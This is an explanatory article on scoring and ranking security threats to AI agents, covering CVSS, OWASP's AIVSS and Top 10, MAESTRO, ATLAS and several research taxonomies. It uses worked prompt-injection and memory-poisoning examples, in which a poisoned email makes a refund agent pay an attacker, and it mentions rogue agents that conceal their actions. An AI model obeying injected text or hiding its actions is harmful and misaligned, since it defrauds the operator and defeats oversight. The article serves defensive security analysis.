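# Ranking security threats to AI agents by number: threat lists, risk scores and their limits

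## What does it mean to rank threats to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts through tools, sometimes without human approval. A tool is any software the model can use, such as a web search, a database query or a payment service. As companies have given agents work with real consequences, security bodies have begun to publish lists of threats to agents, along with formulas that score a threat or weakness numerically. The scores are meant to help people decide what to deal with first.

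One of the most openly documented formulas comes from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP announced the current version of its scoring system for agents, AIVSS, in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It acknowledges that the field still has no settled definition of an AI agent. Its working definition is a system that sets and pursues goals on its own, plans from its understanding of its surroundings, and acts through external tools with the help of memory. This definition covers both a shop's mail assistant and the controller of a water plant.

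### A refund agent and a poisoned email

A shop might let an agent handle refunds. The agent can read customers' email, look up their orders and issue payments. Its operator has given it a standing instruction, in ordinary English, to refund the price of an order to the card used to pay for it if the customer asks within thirty days. When an email arrives, the surrounding software copies its text into the model's input, below the standing instruction and a description of the tools. If the model then produces text in the form of a tool call, with an amount and an account filled in, the software carries out the call and sends the money.

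An attacker now sends an email that complains about a late parcel and adds, in the tone of an internal notice, that the finance department has approved a manual refund of $500, payable to the bank account below. The model receives the operator's instruction and the attacker's notice as one continuous text. Developers train models to give the operator's words more weight, which often works, but the markers that separate the email from the rest are also just input, and nothing forces the model to follow them. If the model treats the notice as an instruction, it writes a tool call to send the refund to the attacker's account.

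Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. Language models have no equally firm separation between instructions and data.

### Threat, vulnerability, severity, likelihood, risk

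The poisoned email is a threat, a way harm could happen, and it applies to any agent that reads mail from strangers. A vulnerability is a weakness in a specific system that a threat can use. This shop has one in its payment tool, which accepts any bank account when it could accept only the card that paid for the order. Severity is how bad the result would be if somebody used the vulnerability, regardless of how likely that is. Likelihood is the chance or yearly frequency of the harmful event. Risk combines likelihood and loss, most simply by multiplying them.

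Suppose the shop's owner has estimates for three threats. The figures are invented.

| Threat to the refund agent | Times a year | Loss each time | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email redirects a refund | 40 | $500 | $20,000 |
| An email makes the agent send out the customer database | 0.01 (once a century) | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| A flood of junk email runs up the bill for the model | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |

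The leaked database ranks first by severity and the junk mail last, and ranking by likelihood reverses the order. The redirected refund ranks first by yearly loss, although it is neither the costliest event nor the most frequent. A ranking of vulnerabilities would be different again, because repairs do not match threats one to one. Restricting the payment tool to the original card would stop nearly all the redirected refunds but would not prevent the leak. Yearly loss also does not account for how large a single loss the owner can survive, so an owner whom a million-dollar loss would ruin may sensibly rank the leak first.

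The question "what is the biggest threat?" has no answer until someone says which of these orders they want, and published lists are often imprecise about which one they use. OWASP, for instance, calls its ten entries "risks" but ranks them from most to least severe, based on expert assessments.

### Reading a CVSS vector

For software in general, the usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The current specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), comes from a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. An analyst answers eleven questions about a vulnerability, the abbreviated answers make up a "vector", and a calculator converts the vector into a score from 0 to 10. For the refund agent's weakness to the poisoned email, a defensible vector would be:

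`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N` for the way the attack works, continued by `/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:H/SA:N` for its impact.

Attack Vector (AV) records whether an attack arrives over a Network, from an Adjacent network, Locally or by Physical contact. The score rises with distance, on the assumption that more people can attack from far away. The refund agent gets Network if it fetches the mail itself. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) makes the value depend on which system receives the malicious data. A flaw in a browser that triggers when the data arrives counts as Network, while a flaw in a word processor that later opens a file from the browser counts as Local. By that rule, a refund agent that works through a folder of messages from a separate mail program would get Local, even though the attack looks the same to the attacker.

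Attack Complexity (AC) records whether the attacker must get around a built-in defence, and Attack Requirements (AT) records whether success depends on conditions in the running system, such as winning a race between two processes. Here AC is Low because the shop has no filter against injected instructions, and AT is None because the email needs no special timing. Both are the more severe values. Neither metric suits a language model very well, because an injected instruction may work on three attempts in ten even if the attacker changes nothing between them. FIRST does not accept the number of attempts as a reason to rate AC High. AT does allow for attacks that need several tries, but it has only two values, so an attack that works three times in ten would get the same rating as one that works three times in a thousand.

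Privileges Required (PR) is None because anybody can email the shop. If the agent accepted messages only from staff accounts, PR would be Low. User Interaction (UI) is also None, because the agent opens the mail without help. FIRST's definition of UI counts only humans other than the attacker, and one of OWASP's worked examples seems to get this wrong. An attacker gradually talks an online assistant into a different goal, and OWASP rates UI as Active because the attacker must hold a dialogue. This makes the score lower than it would be under FIRST's definition.

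The remaining six metrics describe impact, three for the vulnerable system, which has the flaw, and three for "subsequent systems", which are others that the flaw affects. Each set rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as None, Low or High. The poisoned email exposes no data and the agent keeps answering mail, so the confidentiality impact (VC) and availability impact (VA) are None. The integrity impact (VI) is High because the attacker steers a decision with direct and serious consequences. The payment service is the subsequent system, and its integrity impact (SI) is High because it now records a payment that nobody authorised. This assumes that other departments also use the service. If only the agent used it, FIRST would treat the two as a single system.

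That last value is debatable. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools. An example in FIRST's user guide seems to conflict with this. In that example, if an application already gives its users restricted access to a shared resource, an attacker who gets more access than intended causes no subsequent impact, because a valid path across the boundary already existed. A refund agent is arguably such an application.

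Changing a single letter in a vector can move a score into a different severity band. Two of OWASP's worked examples have vectors that differ only in Privileges Required. The score is 9.3 with None and 8.7 with Low, which makes the first Critical and the second High. FIRST rates scores of 9.0 and above as Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, and zero as None.

### What the score leaves out

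The eleven answers yield a base score, which measures severity, not risk. FIRST makes this point in a section heading of the user guide, and *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The refund agent's vector stays the same whether a thousand people send poisoned emails or nobody does. It also doesn't reflect financial losses, the number of customers affected or regulatory duties, which FIRST places outside the scope of CVSS.

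Two optional groups of metrics adjust the score to a particular case. The Threat group has one metric, for whether attacks or working attack code are known. The Environmental group lets an organisation enter its own defences and the importance of the system. When both are filled in, FIRST considers the score "much closer to 'Risk'", though it is still not a measure of risk itself. Many readers never use these groups, because NVD supplies only base metrics. When a vendor announces a flaw without details, NVD assumes the worst and scores it 10.0, so a top score sometimes reflects missing information.

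The type of scale also limits how the numbers can be used. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so the distances between values have no fixed meaning. A runner who finishes second may be a second or an hour behind the winner. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal distances mean equal amounts. Severity bands are ordinal. The scores behind them are based on experts' judgements about which of two vectors is worse. Those judgements alone do not establish that equal differences in score mean equal differences in harm, even though the scores look like interval data. OWASP states that its AIVSS scores are not interval data.

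When severity ratings are averaged, the way the bands are numbered can change which agent looks worse. For example, one agent might have a Critical finding and a Low one, while another has two High ones. If the bands are numbered from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical), the averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second agent looks worse. If Critical counts as 10 instead, the averages are 5.5 and 3, and the first agent looks worse. Both numberings keep the bands in the right order, and an ordinal scale contains only order, so nothing in the findings can show which numbering is correct. Sums have the same problem, since an average is a sum divided by a count. Unlike someone adding dollars, anyone who adds ordinal values needs a reason to think that the steps are equal or that their inequality doesn't distort the result.

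OWASP accordingly tells users never to average AIVSS scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, but to treat 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningfully different because a band boundary lies between them. This is a little odd, because the boundary is a convention AIVSS took from CVSS, and gaps of nearly the same size change the priority only where they cross it. The AIVSS formula itself adds points for agent characteristics to a CVSS score, so it needs the same kind of justification as any other sum.

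### Who wants a ranking, and for what

How much these limits matter depends on how the scores are used. Teams often use them to decide which flaws to repair first, and NVD describes CVSS as a factor in that decision. An ordinal scale is enough for this purpose, because a team choosing between two flaws only needs to know which to fix first.

OWASP wants its scores to inform decisions to keep an agent in service, limit its features or withdraw it. A company that turns this into a rule, such as blocking any release that scores above 7.0, assumes that 7.0 means roughly the same thing for a refund agent as for an agent that writes code. Auditors have to be able to retrace how a score was reached, and the vector lets them do this. FIRST requires anyone who publishes CVSS data to give the vector along with the score. For audit and compliance work, OWASP has also published a mapping between AIVSS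 and AIUC-1, a standard for certifying agents. To set a premium for the refund agent, an insurer has to estimate the yearly loss in money, and neither a CVSS score nor an AIVSS score includes that estimate.

### Why a separate score for agents?

AIVSS's developers think that CVSS, even when used properly, leaves out part of what makes agents dangerous. Writing about an earlier version of AIVSS in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, Huang said that traditional scoring systems suit conventional software but work poorly for agents. OWASP gives three reasons. Agents can chain several weaknesses together on their own. They turn ordinary language into actions on other systems, so a flaw crosses boundaries that would once have contained it. Their behaviour also varies from run to run, so the same attack may work once and fail the next time.

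OWASP compares an SQL injection flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. It argues that the second case is far worse. The example is weaker than it looks, because CVSS scores are already based on a reasonable worst case. If an attacker can take the whole database, the confidentiality impact is High whether or not an agent emails the data. The point about chains is stronger but only partly right. FIRST lets analysts score a chain of vulnerabilities as a unit by combining the easiest way in with the worst result. But they can only score a chain they know about, and an agent may put together one that no analyst has listed.

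An attack on the agent's memory is a stronger example. Suppose the poisoned email, besides asking for $500, plants a false rule in the refund agent's long-term memory, so that every refund above a certain amount goes to the attacker's account for months. The CVSS vector would be the same for both attacks, because Integrity was already rated High for the single payment and High is the top rating.

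## How are general lists of agent threats drawn up?

Anyone who scores an agent's weaknesses starts from a list of things to look for. An assessor who doesn't know about attacks on an agent's memory would not think to ask whether an email could plant a false refund rule there. People draw up lists for agents of every kind in at least five ways. A committee may agree on categories, analysts may work through a diagram of a system, cataloguers may collect attackers' techniques, a language model may generate candidates, or researchers may sort the threats described in published papers. Each method leaves different gaps, and the way a list divides up threats affects which of them ranks highest.

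### Agreement among experts

OWASP has two lists of ten that are easy to confuse. One contains the core risks that AIVSS scores. The other is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released on 9 December and credits to more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who lead the project, describe in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* how the list was made. Their group had been publishing guidance on agents since February 2025, including a longer taxonomy of threats. It circulated a public draft of the Top 10, received thousands of comments, and consulted a review board with members from NIST (the US standards institute), the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, among others. How the group ranked the ten threats is a separate question from how it chose them.

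The first four definitions below follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The rest follow Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who also name an incident for six of the ten categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objective or its decisions | EchoLeak (hidden prompts made an assistant leak data) |
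| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, because of an ambiguous prompt, excessive privileges or poisoned input | Amazon Q (a coding assistant) |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it inherited | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, prompt, plugin or other agent changes behaviour or exposes data | GitHub MCP exploit (MCP is a standard for connecting agents to tools) |
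| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT (an early autonomous agent) |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content changes behaviour long after the first contact | Gemini (Google's assistant) |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more damage at each | None |
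| ASI09 Human–Agent Trust Exploitation | Confident explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on aims of its own | Replit (a coding platform) |

The announcement by Sotiropoulos and colleagues supports their claim that these "are not theoretical risks" better for some categories than for others. For forged messages between agents, cascading failures and misplaced trust, they describe a kind of event without naming a case. For privilege abuse, they mention only leaked credentials in general.

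The longer taxonomy, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), lists 17 threats. It derives them from a reference architecture, a generic diagram of an agent with its language model, tools, long-term memory and other data sources, by looking for the attacks that each part makes possible. A second diagram adds more agents that exchange messages. The threats are memory poisoning, tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, cascading hallucination, goal manipulation, deceptive behaviour, untraceable actions, identity spoofing, overwhelming the human reviewer, unexpected code execution, poisoned communication between agents, rogue agents, human attacks on groups of agents, manipulation of users, abuse of the protocols that link agents, and supply chain compromise.

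OWASP also arranges the threats as a series of questions for an assessor. If the agent decides its own steps, the assessor considers goal manipulation, deceptive behaviour and untraceable actions. If the agent relies on stored memory, the assessor adds memory poisoning and cascading hallucination, in which an agent stores a false statement and later treats it as true. In one example attack, which closely resembles the planted refund rule, an attacker corrupts the refund policies in a memory that several customer-service agents share, and the other agents then apply the corrupted policies.

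The Top 10 has too few places for all seventeen threats, so resource overload and untraceable actions have no entry of their own, although the junk mail on the shop owner's list is a plain case of resource overload. The limit of ten is a publishing convention, and a threat left out may still matter a great deal to a particular shop.

OWASP also leaves out some threats on purpose. The longer taxonomy covers only what is new or different in agents and refers readers to OWASP's other lists for the rest. It treats weaknesses in document retrieval, where a system looks up texts to answer from, as a problem of language models in general, so an assessor who used only the lists for agents would miss them. The taxonomy does not keep to this boundary consistently. According to the text, supply chain attacks need no new entry because another OWASP list covers them, yet supply chain compromise is threat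 number 17. The entries on deceptive behaviour also conflict. The summary table defines it as something that arises without malicious input, while the detailed description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. These inconsistencies probably arose because many people drafted the text together.

### Working through the architecture

Threat modelling means examining a system as an attacker would, before an attack happens. OWASP sums it up in four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Established methods such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack on ordinary software, help answer the second. MAESTRO, a method from an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, extends STRIDE to agents by dividing the system into seven layers, which an analyst examines one at a time.

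For the refund agent, the layers would be roughly as follows. The foundation model is the language model that reads the email. Data operations supply it with information, here from the order database and the long-term memory. The agent framework is the software that plans steps and turns the model's output into tool calls. Deployment and infrastructure are the servers and accounts that run all this. Evaluation and observability include the logs that might reveal a run of odd refunds. Security and compliance, such as identity checks, apply across the other layers. The agent ecosystem is the outside services and plugins, including the payment service.

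The main advantage over a committee is that the analyst has to look at the dull parts too. An analyst who reaches the fifth layer has to consider missing logs, for example, which few people would name if asked for the most frightening thing an agent can do.

An OWASP table links MAESTRO's layers to the ten core risks in AIVSS, with exactly two risks for each layer. For example, it lists goal manipulation and untraceability under the foundation model, and tool misuse and supply chain risk under the ecosystem. This even split probably reflects the table's layout more than where agents fail. OWASP calls the table non-exhaustive and notes that agent risks often cross layers.

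Reviewing the layers one at a time also tends to miss attacks that cross between them. When the attacker's email succeeds, the mail service has delivered a valid message, the model has produced a well-formed tool call, and the payment service has received a request from a recognised account. Each layer has worked correctly, and the failure lies in the path between them. People are also easy to overlook, because someone like a manager who approves two hundred refunds a day and has stopped reading them does not fit neatly into any of the seven layers.

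OWASP did not follow MAESTRO in its own taxonomy. It argued that formal methods can discourage newcomers and that MAESTRO also covers traditional machine learning and application threats, which it wanted to exclude. OWASP still recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO.

### Cataloguing what attackers do

Defenders of ordinary networks often use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE's catalogue for AI is ATLAS. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes it as a collection of tactics and techniques modelled after ATT&CK. A tactic is what an attacker wants at a given stage, such as getting data out of a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

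An analyst adds to such a catalogue by dividing an account of an attack into stages and filing each stage under a known technique or a new one. The email attack on the refund agent would have at least two stages. The attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, then uses the agent's own payment tool to move the money. Other attacks share these stages, so a defender can see which techniques recur, even when the attacks look quite different.

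Evidence that a technique works varies in strength. Criminals may have used it against a company, a researcher may have demonstrated it in a laboratory, or someone may only have argued that it should work. Nguyen and colleagues sort their threats along these lines, into those already in use, those supported by a demonstration or a theoretical argument, and those still emerging. Readers need that distinction to estimate likelihood, because a technique that many criminals use and one that a single laboratory has shown both count as "known".

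A catalogue of attackers' methods covers few failures that happen without an attacker. OWASP gives the example of an agent that reads "clear cache" as an order to delete the root directory, the top folder that contains everything else on the machine. An attacker could cause this, but so could an honest user who words a request badly. The catalogue also lacks new attacks until someone reports them and an analyst writes them up.

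When one list is slow to add threats, lists that copy from it can be late too. The US Defense Department's guide to AI cybersecurity risk, dated July 2025, takes its threats from ATLAS. Nguyen and colleagues criticise the guide because those threats centre on classical machine learning attacks, and because it offers no controls for prompt injection from web pages or for false descriptions in a directory of tools. Yet they rate ATLAS the best of 16 frameworks on the exploitation of trust between agents. The guide may have drawn on a narrower or older selection of ATLAS threats than the one they scored. Either way, a list copied from a catalogue is not automatically updated when the catalogue is.

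### Letting a language model enumerate

Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce a much longer list of threats to systems in which several agents share memory and delegate work to one another. They submitted the study in response to a NIST request for information.

The researchers began with a description of how such systems work, which ran to 86 chapters and thousands of pages. For each component, connection and mode of operation, they prompted a model to reason like an attacker and to explain how every threat differed from the known risks of a single AI model that keeps no memory. This yielded about 1,700 candidate threats in twelve areas. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did a first review, and the team then revised or removed candidates that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope. The abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but the method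 section describes only this one reviewer. The researchers then wrote a literature search for each of "approximately 1,700" threats, so the review seems to have removed few candidates. The searches were still under way when they published the paper.

The final taxonomy groups the threats under 193 main items in nine categories. Data leakage, non-determinism (an agent's tendency to behave differently from run to run) and trust exploitation have 34 items each. Agent-tool coupling has 21, identity and provenance 19, memory poisoning and workflow architecture 16 each, and timing and monitoring 12. Injection, the category closest to the poisoned email, has seven.

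Some entries describe threats that a committee might well overlook. In one, a system approves requests automatically if no human responds within two hours. An attacker submits a risky request on a Friday, and the action goes through before anyone returns on Monday. Another is relevant to the refund agent. A manager has to approve refunds above $500, but an attacker with access to a shared configuration file raises that limit to $50,000 for every agent that uses the file.

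But a model can produce plausible threats far faster than people can check them. Two entries describe, in almost the same words, coding suggestions that run tools without showing the user. Another claims that costs undergo an "N-factorial explosion" when agents keep revising one another's work, but calculates the increase as 3³ = 27 times for three agents and 3⁵ = 243 times for five. This growth is exponential, not factorial, and it happens only if every revision by one agent sets off a full round of revisions by the next. Some entries break off in the middle of a number. These flaws suggest that one review was not enough for so much text, though they don't show that the threats are unreal.

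The list's gaps depend on the starting material and the instructions. One of the ten parts of the system description is about NVIDIA's NeMo software, and the reviewer's certificate also came from NVIDIA, so the list probably reflects NVIDIA's products more than other companies' products. The prompts also steered the model away from risks that single models already face, which are likely to be the most pressing ones for a shop with one refund agent.

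### What the coverage scores measure

Nguyen and colleagues used the 193 items to test 16 existing frameworks, including the OWASP and MITRE lists. They scored each framework on each item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for direct and specific mitigation. A framework's "coverage" is the share of items on which it scores 2 or 3.

| Framework | Items scoring 2 or 3 | Items scoring 3 |
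|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit (CDAO) | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD (threats and defences for agents) | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

The next four frameworks by score are the EU cybersecurity agency's (50.8%), NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (48.7%), Google's (44.0%) and the US Government Accountability Office's (40.9%). The responsible AI guidelines of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit score lowest, at 6.2%. All but five of the 193 items are covered by at least one framework.

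OWASP's 65.3% corresponds to 126 of the 193 threats, but for 98 of those its guidance is only moderate or indirect. It offers direct and specific mitigation for 28 threats, about one in seven of the total, and little or nothing for the remaining 67.

The abstract's statement that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category" cannot be true if coverage has the meaning given above. The nine categories together contain all 193 items, so a framework that covers more than half of the items must cover more than half of at least one category. Five frameworks have totals above 50%, including one at 65.3%.

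The category averages support the same conclusion. Because every item scores at least 1, a framework's average equals 1, plus the share of items scoring 2 or 3, plus the share scoring 3. For OWASP overall, this gives the published average: 1 + 0.653 + 0.145 = 1.798. The share scoring 3 can't exceed the share scoring 2 or 3, so an average above 2 means that more than half the items are covered. OWASP averages 2.16 on identity and provenance, so it must cover at least 58% of that category. The highest averages for injection, memory poisoning, trust exploitation and workflow architecture are also above 2.

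Nguyen and colleagues may have meant something else. One of their charts shows the average score of all 16 frameworks for each category. According to its caption, no category reaches 1.6, the level at which "a majority of frameworks provide meaningful coverage". The averages range from 1.231 for non-determinism and 1.340 for data leakage up to 1.578 for memory poisoning. But 1.6 is not a natural threshold, because an average of 1.578 could arise with anywhere between 29% and 58% of the individual scores at 2 or 3, depending on how many were 3s. The safest reading is that the 16 frameworks are weak on average, above all on non-determinism, while the best of them cover more than half of several categories at least indirectly.

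The order of the frameworks is less secure. To find the "most mature" ones, the researchers combined the average score, with a weight of 60%, and coverage, with a weight of 40%. As the average already contains coverage, coverage counts twice. If the average is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which reproduces the published results, the formula reduces to:

maturity = 0.7 × (share scoring 2 or 3) + 0.3 × (share scoring 3)

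An item with indirect guidance thus earns 0.7 points, and direct mitigation adds only 0.3. Under this rule, ATFAA-SHIELD ranks third with six direct mitigations, ahead of ATLAS with 19. If only direct mitigation counted, ATLAS would rank second. Other differences are tiny. The Defense Department's toolkit leads on threats to agents in operation with an average of 1.651 against OWASP's 1.642, a difference of one point on one of the 109 items.

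The items also differ greatly in size, since each is a heading that can group few or many threats. One heading, on approval and user attention, covers three. Another, on workflow architecture, covers at least 111, or more than 6% of all the candidates, but still counts as one item in 193, about half a percent. Coverage is therefore the share of headings a framework addresses, not the share of threats. It is an even poorer measure of risk, because an item about a far-fetched manipulation of server load counts as much as one about a common attack, so a framework can lose coverage by ignoring the far-fetched item even though its users may be almost as secure.

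### Sorting the research literature

Researchers can also build a list from published studies. For *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) searched academic databases for work from 2022 to 2026 that combined terms for agents with terms for attacks, then followed up the references. They kept 66 studies that attacked an agent, analysed a weakness in one of its parts, examined its interactions with people or other systems, or proposed a classification of threats to agents. They excluded papers on tricking a chatbot into giving forbidden answers unless the attack involved something specific to agents, such as memory or tools.

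The researchers then read the studies for targets, points of entry, mechanisms and consequences, and merged descriptions that overlapped. Instead of assigning each threat to one category, they describe it along four dimensions:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S stands for the surfaces affected, such as memory or a tool. B is the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, P is the security property it violates, and A is the kind of agent it has been tested on. A threat can have several labels in each dimension. The email that plants a false refund rule might get memory, reasoning and the payment tool under S, the boundary between the agent and outside content under B, and integrity under P. It might get single agent under A if the test involved only one agent.

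This avoids the argument, unavoidable with a list of ten, over whether the planted rule belongs to memory poisoning or to tool misuse. However, the labels show only that the attack affects both memory and payments, not that the false rule came before the payments. That order matters to a defender who wants to stop the attack early.

A label under A means that researchers have tried the attack in that setting, but a missing label does not mean that the attack would fail there. Baek and colleagues therefore examine separately the 22 studies that carried out an attack and released code, data or other material, along with 11 benchmarks. This evidence mainly covers attacks through prompts, memory and tools, usually against single agents. Attacks that unfold over a long time, involve people, or spread through complicated groups of agents get less attention.

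A list drawn from the literature reflects these preferences. An attack on one agent that succeeds or fails within minutes is much easier to test than one that corrupts a company's agents over six months, so researchers publish more papers about quick attacks. Baek and colleagues say the gaps they found describe the studies they selected, not all existing research. The number of papers on a threat would be a poor measure of how often it occurs in the world.

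### How much the lists overlap

OWASP has published a table that matches each category in its Top 10 with one primary and two secondary risks from its list of ten AIVSS core risks.

| Top 10 category | Primary AIVSS risk | Secondary AIVSS risks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Goal manipulation | Memory manipulation; critical systems |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Tool misuse | Multi-agent exploitation; critical systems |
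| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Access control | Impersonation; untraceability |
| Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply chain | Tool misuse; multi-agent exploitation |
| Unexpected Code Execution | Tool misuse | Access control; critical systems |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | Memory manipulation | Goal manipulation; cascading failures |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Multi-agent exploitation | Access control; impersonation |
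| Cascading Failures | Cascading failures | Multi-agent exploitation; memory manipulation |
| Human–Agent Trust Exploitation | Impersonation | Goal manipulation; access control |
| Rogue Agents | Access control | Untraceability; goal manipulation |

Access control appears in half the rows. Tool misuse is the primary counterpart of two Top 10 categories because the Top 10 treats code execution separately and AIVSS does not. Two AIVSS risks, untraceability and insecure interaction with critical systems, are never the primary counterpart of a category, so they have no category of their own in the Top 10.

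Some of the matches are strained. Human–Agent Trust Exploitation is about people believing an agent's confident explanation, which can happen without any impersonation. OWASP does not claim that the lists correspond one to one, and explains that the Top 10 emphasises attackers' techniques and the ways agents fail, while AIVSS classifies weaknesses in a system. AIVSS treats a rogue agent as the result of failures in access control, traceability and the enforcement of goals, rather than as a weakness itself.

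The lists also draw on each other. According to OWASP, the Top 10 is largely based on the AIVSS categories, and Michael Bargury, who co-leads AIVSS, sat on the Top 10's review board. AIVSS draws on MAESTRO, and OWASP's taxonomy of 17 threats draws on work by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and several companies. The presence of memory poisoning on several of these lists is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than it would be if the groups had worked independently.

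### What grouping does to a ranking

The difference between the two OWASP lists can change which threat comes first, even when the incidents are the same. In an invented example, a company records 100 incidents, of which 46 are tool misuse, 30 are goal hijacking and 24 are privilege abuse. In 20 of the 46 tool misuse incidents, the agent ran an attacker's code. The AIVSS grouping counts those 20 as tool misuse, which comes first with 46. The Top 10 puts them in a separate category for code execution, so tool misuse falls to 26 and goal hijacking comes first with 30.

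Broad categories also tend to rank higher when people rank by severity. CVSS rates a reasonable worst case, and an assessor who chooses one scenario to represent a whole category will tend to pick a bad one. A category with 111 threats is more likely to include a catastrophic one than a category with three. If the assessor averaged the threats instead, the harmless ones would lower the score, and broad categories might no longer rank higher.

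The categories in a list can also overlap. The email that obtains $500 from the refund agent both hijacks the agent's goal and makes it misuse its payment tool. Analysts may count the incident under goal hijacking, because that is how the attacker got in, or under tool misuse, because that is what the agent did. If they count it under both, the category totals will add up to more than the number of incidents. Losses can be double-counted in the same way. If a report enters the shop owner's expected loss of $20,000 a year from redirected refunds under both headings, the total will be $40,000.

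The order of repairs can go wrong in the same way. If goal hijacking and tool misuse rank first and second because of the same emails, restricting the payment tool removes most of the loss behind both. An owner who then works on the second item may spend money on a problem that is mostly solved, while the leaked customer database, ranked third, has still not been addressed.

A company can avoid some of this by recording each incident once, in detail, with all the labels that apply, much as Baek and colleagues do for threats in the literature. It can then group the same records by point of entry, by the part of the agent affected or by the kind of harm, and see whether the same threat ranks first each time. If the top threat changes with the grouping, the company has to choose the grouping that fits its decision. It would group by point of entry if it is buying filters for incoming mail, or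 by affected tool if it is deciding which permissions to withdraw.

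## How is a list made for one sector or one kind of agent?

After a company decides how to group threats, it still has to work out which ones apply to its own agent, and general lists are little help. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) argues that taxonomies and benchmarks for AI models have the same limitation, because neither identifies which risks are relevant to a particular use.

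A domain list, written for one sector or one kind of agent, can be more specific because its compilers already know what is worth protecting, which tools the agent has, who can write to its inputs, what counts as harm, and which actions nobody can undo. These details are quite different for the shop's refund agent and for an agent that watches a computer network for attacks.

| | Refund agent | Network monitor |
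|---|---|---|
| Worth protecting | Money and customer records | Prompt, accurate alerts |
| Tools | Email, order lookup, payments | Traffic recording, attack detection, alerts |
| Who can write to its inputs | Anybody with the shop's email address | Anybody who can send traffic across the network |
| Harm | A wrong payment or a leak | A late or missed alert |
| Cannot be undone | Money sent to a stranger's account, records sent out | An intrusion that finished before the alert |

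A threat list for one sector or kind of agent probably depends most on who can reach the agent's inputs. An agent that monitors a network reads its traffic, so an attacker can affect the agent by attacking the network, even without knowing the agent is there.

### An agent that watches a network

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built such an agent at Texas Tech University and published a ranked list of threats to it in *Securing Agentic AI*. One module captures packets, the small units in which data travels. Others measure delay and bandwidth and look for signs of attack, such as repeated password guesses. A language model reads the results along with past records, explains what looks unusual, and recommends a response or carries it out. The remaining modules write logs, pass messages and run a dashboard where an administrator can override the agent. A tuning component reads a file of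 past attacks and sets how long to record traffic when something seems wrong.

The researchers placed ten threats on the seven layers of MAESTRO and scored each one with the formula

R = P × I × E

P is likelihood, I is impact, and E is exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could carry out the threat given the system's exposure, the access required and the complexity of the attack. Each factor is scored 1 for Low, 2 for Medium or 3 for High. One table in the paper maps threats to layers, and another scores the threats. Where the tables give different main layers for a threat, both are listed below, with the scoring table's layer second.

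| Threat | Example on the network | Main layer | P × I × E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | A flood of logs uses up the model's capacity | Infrastructure | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| Chain-of-thought manipulation | The agent takes an attack for a normal backup | Foundation model | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| Planning and reasoning exploitation | An attacker disguises a flood of traffic as load balancing | Agent framework | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
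| Multi-agent exploitation | Poisoned shared memory misleads another agent | Ecosystem / agent framework | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 |
| Instruction manipulation | A planted log entry changes the threshold for alerts | Ecosystem / agent framework | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |
| Memory and context manipulation | An altered alert history hides a repeat attack | Foundation model / agent framework | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
| Critical system interaction | A spoofed trigger causes a harmful firewall update | Infrastructure | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
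| Supply chain compromise | A tainted plugin leaks data | Security and compliance / data operations | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
| Goal manipulation | The agent comes to favour speed over security | Agent framework | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 |
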